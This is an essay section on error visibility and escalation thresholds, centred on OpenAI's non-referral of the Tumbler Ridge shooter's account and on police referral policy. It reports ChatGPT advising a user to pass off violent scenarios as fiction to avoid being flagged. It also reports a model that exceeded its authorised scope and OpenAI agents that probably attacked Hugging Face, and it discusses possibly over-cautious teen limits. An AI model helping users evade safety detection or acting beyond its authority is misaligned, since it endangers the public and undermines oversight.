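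### Drug approval

The difference in visibility is greater for a drug regulator's errors. If it approves a drug that harms people, the victims are identifiable and have doctors and lawyers. If it delays a good drug by two years, the patients who die in the meantime appear to have died of their disease, and their families may never learn that a treatment was under review. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960, led the United States to tighten its drug law in 1962, and it is hard to name a delayed drug that is equally notorious.

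Demanding another trial is roughly the regulator's equivalent of escalating. Suppose a new drug would save 1,000 lives a year if it works, but there is a 10% chance that it is harmful and would kill 5,000 people before being withdrawn. Another trial would settle the matter but take two years. On average, waiting for the trial would lead to 0.9 × 2,000 = 1,800 deaths and immediate approval to 0.1 × 5,000 = 500, so the regulator should approve the drug. But if only a tenth of the deaths from delay count against the regulator, the trial appears to lead to only 180 deaths, and the regulator will demand it.

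The feedback is also the reverse of the shop assistant's, because a regulator learns most about a drug by approving it. If it permanently rejects a good drug, it never finds out that it made a mistake.

These numbers are invented, and we can't conclude from the asymmetry alone that real regulators are too strict. A company whose drug is waiting for approval has a strong reason to publicise the delay, and so do patients who know what they are waiting for. In 1988 AIDS activists protested at the headquarters of the US Food and Drug Administration, which later introduced faster routes to approval for drugs against serious diseases. Delay became visible once the people it harmed had organised, which people who have not yet fallen ill can't do.

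### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Six of the victims were at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police. People, not a language model, made that decision, so the case is about a company's threshold for escalation.

O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, described how OpenAI handled the account in a letter of 26 February to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether it broke the company's rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but made no referral, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

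Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the user had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. Some employees wanted to alert the Canadian authorities, but OpenAI's leaders decided against it. The company said it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress caused by involving the police unnecessarily.

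Until the shooting, nobody outside OpenAI could have objected to its decision not to contact the police. The police did not know there was anything to report, and the user had no reason to complain that they hadn't been told. If she had never attacked anyone, the decision would probably have stayed unknown, whether it was right or wrong.

O'Leary's letter also says that reviewers can now refer a user who has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, if there may still be a risk of imminent violence. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Both the old and new criteria require an imminent risk, but OpenAI now needs less evidence to conclude that there is one. O'Leary writes that the company would have referred the account under the new protocol.

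OpenAI had begun to revise its criteria before the shooting, so the revision was not purely a response to it. Writing 16 days after the shooting, O'Leary dated the work with outside experts on the criteria to "several months ago". She gives no exact date for the new version. The commitments that clearly came after the shooting were to strengthen the criteria further with the Canadian government, set up direct contacts with Canadian police and get better at detecting banned users who return. The shooter had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

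The shooting does not prove that OpenAI under-escalated in June 2025, because that depends on the risk as it appeared then. The people who gave the assurance that the company would now refer the account already knew about the shooting. A referral might also have changed little, since local police had already visited the shooter's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. But a report of violent scenarios might have given them the evidence they lacked.

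A lower threshold for referral helps only if an account reaches a reviewer. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* relays a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT advised the shooter, on her second account, to present violent scenarios as fiction to avoid being flagged again. If so, better detection might have mattered more than a different threshold.

### The price of reporting more people

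A lower threshold mostly burdens users who would never have hurt anyone. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), the computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown expects OpenAI's stricter system to flag more people wrongly. He points to automatic reports of child abuse images, which have caught parents who photographed their child in the bath, and to no-fly lists that innocent people struggled to get off. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, the internet law specialist Michael Geist compares such monitoring to Google reading people's emails and reporting on them.

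The number of false reports can be large because attackers are rare. Suppose reviewers look at 100,000 flagged accounts, ten of which belong to people who will attack someone. With a strict criterion, the company reports eight of the ten and 1% of everyone else, or about 1,000 harmless people. With a looser one, it reports nine of the ten and 5% of everyone else, or about 5,000 harmless people. The looser criterion catches one more attacker but adds 4,000 false reports. If the police prevent half of the attacks they hear about, the company makes 8,000 more false reports for each additional attack prevented. This may be worthwhile if a false report leads to a short conversation with the police, but it is hardly worthwhile if it leads to weeks in custody.

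*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a referral that led to a Brazilian farmer spending 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic bracelet. He was accused of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI linked to a report of the case as evidence that its referrals disrupt violent plans, but outsiders cannot yet tell whether the referral saved a child's life or put an innocent man in custody.

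OpenAI made more than 200 referrals worldwide between July and September 2026. That is a tiny number for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it is too low or too high. Rijo notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many referrals led to arrests or charges and published no figure for earlier quarters. Without earlier figures, even the effect of the new criteria on the number of referrals is unknown.

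### Pressure from courts and lawmakers

Since the shooting, the people with power over OpenAI have mostly pushed for more referrals to the police. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police (Futurism, *Too Little, Too Late*). Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, counts 38 lawsuits in the federal court for northern California over the shooting, including one that British Columbia filed on 21 September. The province claims that OpenAI had a duty to warn the police, based on a 1976 California ruling about a psychotherapist. No court has yet applied that duty to an AI company.

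If a court accepts the claim, a missed referral could cost OpenAI a great deal of money. The company would have a similar reason to avoid false referrals only if people it wrongly reported could also sue, but they may not find out who reported them. If they don't, the legal pressure would be as lopsided as the pressure from user ratings, but it would favour escalation.

On 3 December a judge in the same court ordered the release of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, with narrow redactions, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Global News gives 8 December as the unsealing date. OpenAI's decision is fairly judged by how serious the risk looked before the attack, and the logs may allow outsiders to assess that.

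The Canadian government was more cautious in Bill C-34, which it introduced in June. The responsible minister, Marc Miller, called OpenAI's failure to report the account "an egregious human error", according to CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots, spurred by school shooting*, but the bill does not require AI companies to report violent content to the police. British Columbia's attorney general criticised this omission in Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

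Canada's Bill C-34 makes some escalations easier to see. The text published by the Parliament of Canada requires operators of social media services to disclose any criteria they use for notifying the police about a risk of death or serious injury, and how many notifications they make. Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a group that opposes the bill, writes in the Epoch Times article *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* that section 58 requires chatbot companies to disclose their criteria too. He fears that vague duties and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue will lead these companies to send false positives to the police to be safe.

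That fear is reasonable, though Neilson offers no evidence about how companies have responded to similar laws. The disclosure rule for social media has a related weakness. It covers the number of notifications and the circumstances of each, but not how many proved groundless or how many cases just below the threshold went unreported. The public version also leaves out the circumstances. A company could therefore look more responsible simply by reporting more people.

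### A model that OpenAI held back

Visible incidents can also make a developer stricter about releasing a model. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. An agent that exceeds its authorised scope has made a decision it should have passed to a person.

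OpenAI decided to shelve the model two months after concluding that its agents had probably attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Another overreach would have been very damaging for OpenAI after that incident and the scrutiny that followed, so visibility plausibly contributed to the decision. But the company might have shelved the model on the test results alone. The case also shows that a developer can act on a fault found in testing without waiting for the released model to harm someone. It is little evidence about smaller failures to ask, where the agent stays within its authority but makes a wrong guess, such as about which lamp broke.

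### Do disasters cure the bias?

A disaster can frighten a company into caution, and it can also lead people to look for other errors of the same kind. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that on 5 March, Solomon asked OpenAI to reassess whether the police should see each message it had flagged in the past year. This is close to an audit of silent decisions. It covers the right cases because the flagged messages that OpenAI did not refer include those just below the threshold. If the review found that many of these deserved a referral, OpenAI would have evidence for a lower threshold that did not depend on one shooting.

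The changes can also outlast the publicity. OpenAI's new criteria apply to any user who may be planning violence, and the company has promised a public safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. If the reports included the outcomes of referrals and a sample of cases that reviewers dismissed, they would cover both kinds of error. Trauma researchers already do this in part, measuring both over-triage and under-triage without waiting for a scandal. On this view, a disaster is painful but effective in getting institutions to measure an error they had overlooked.

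The opposing view is that attention fades and the threshold drifts back. People don't see the attacks that referrals prevent, but each false report leaves someone with a grievance, so after several quiet years the referrals may look like an overreaction. Triage offers some evidence of this drift, although the initial improvement there was caused by a revision of the guidelines rather than a disaster. Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update*, followed 281,268 injured patients in a large regional trauma system. Under-triage fell by 15.2% as soon as the new guidelines took effect, then rose by 2.4% a year over the next five years. If both figures are relative changes, under-triage ended only about 4.5% below its starting level, and about 70% of the improvement had been lost.

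Corrections also tend to cover only cases similar to the disaster that prompted them. OpenAI's October announcement, for example, limited reconstructions of past mass attacks and, for teenagers, practical information about weapons. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that the limits for teenagers apply even when a question "appears harmless". Those limits may be over-cautious or a sensible margin of safety, but neither measure in the announcement would make a model more likely to refer an ambiguous housing application to a panel.

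The optimistic view is more convincing for severe harms that someone can trace to a decision, provided the institution keeps counting both kinds of error after the publicity ends. It is much less convincing for small, scattered harms. Suppose assistants at 1,000 housing associations each wrongly delay ten applicants by a year. Together they cause 10,000 years of waiting, but no single case would lead a minister to demand a review. A company that had become very careful about threats of violence could still leave its threshold for escalating these delays unchanged.
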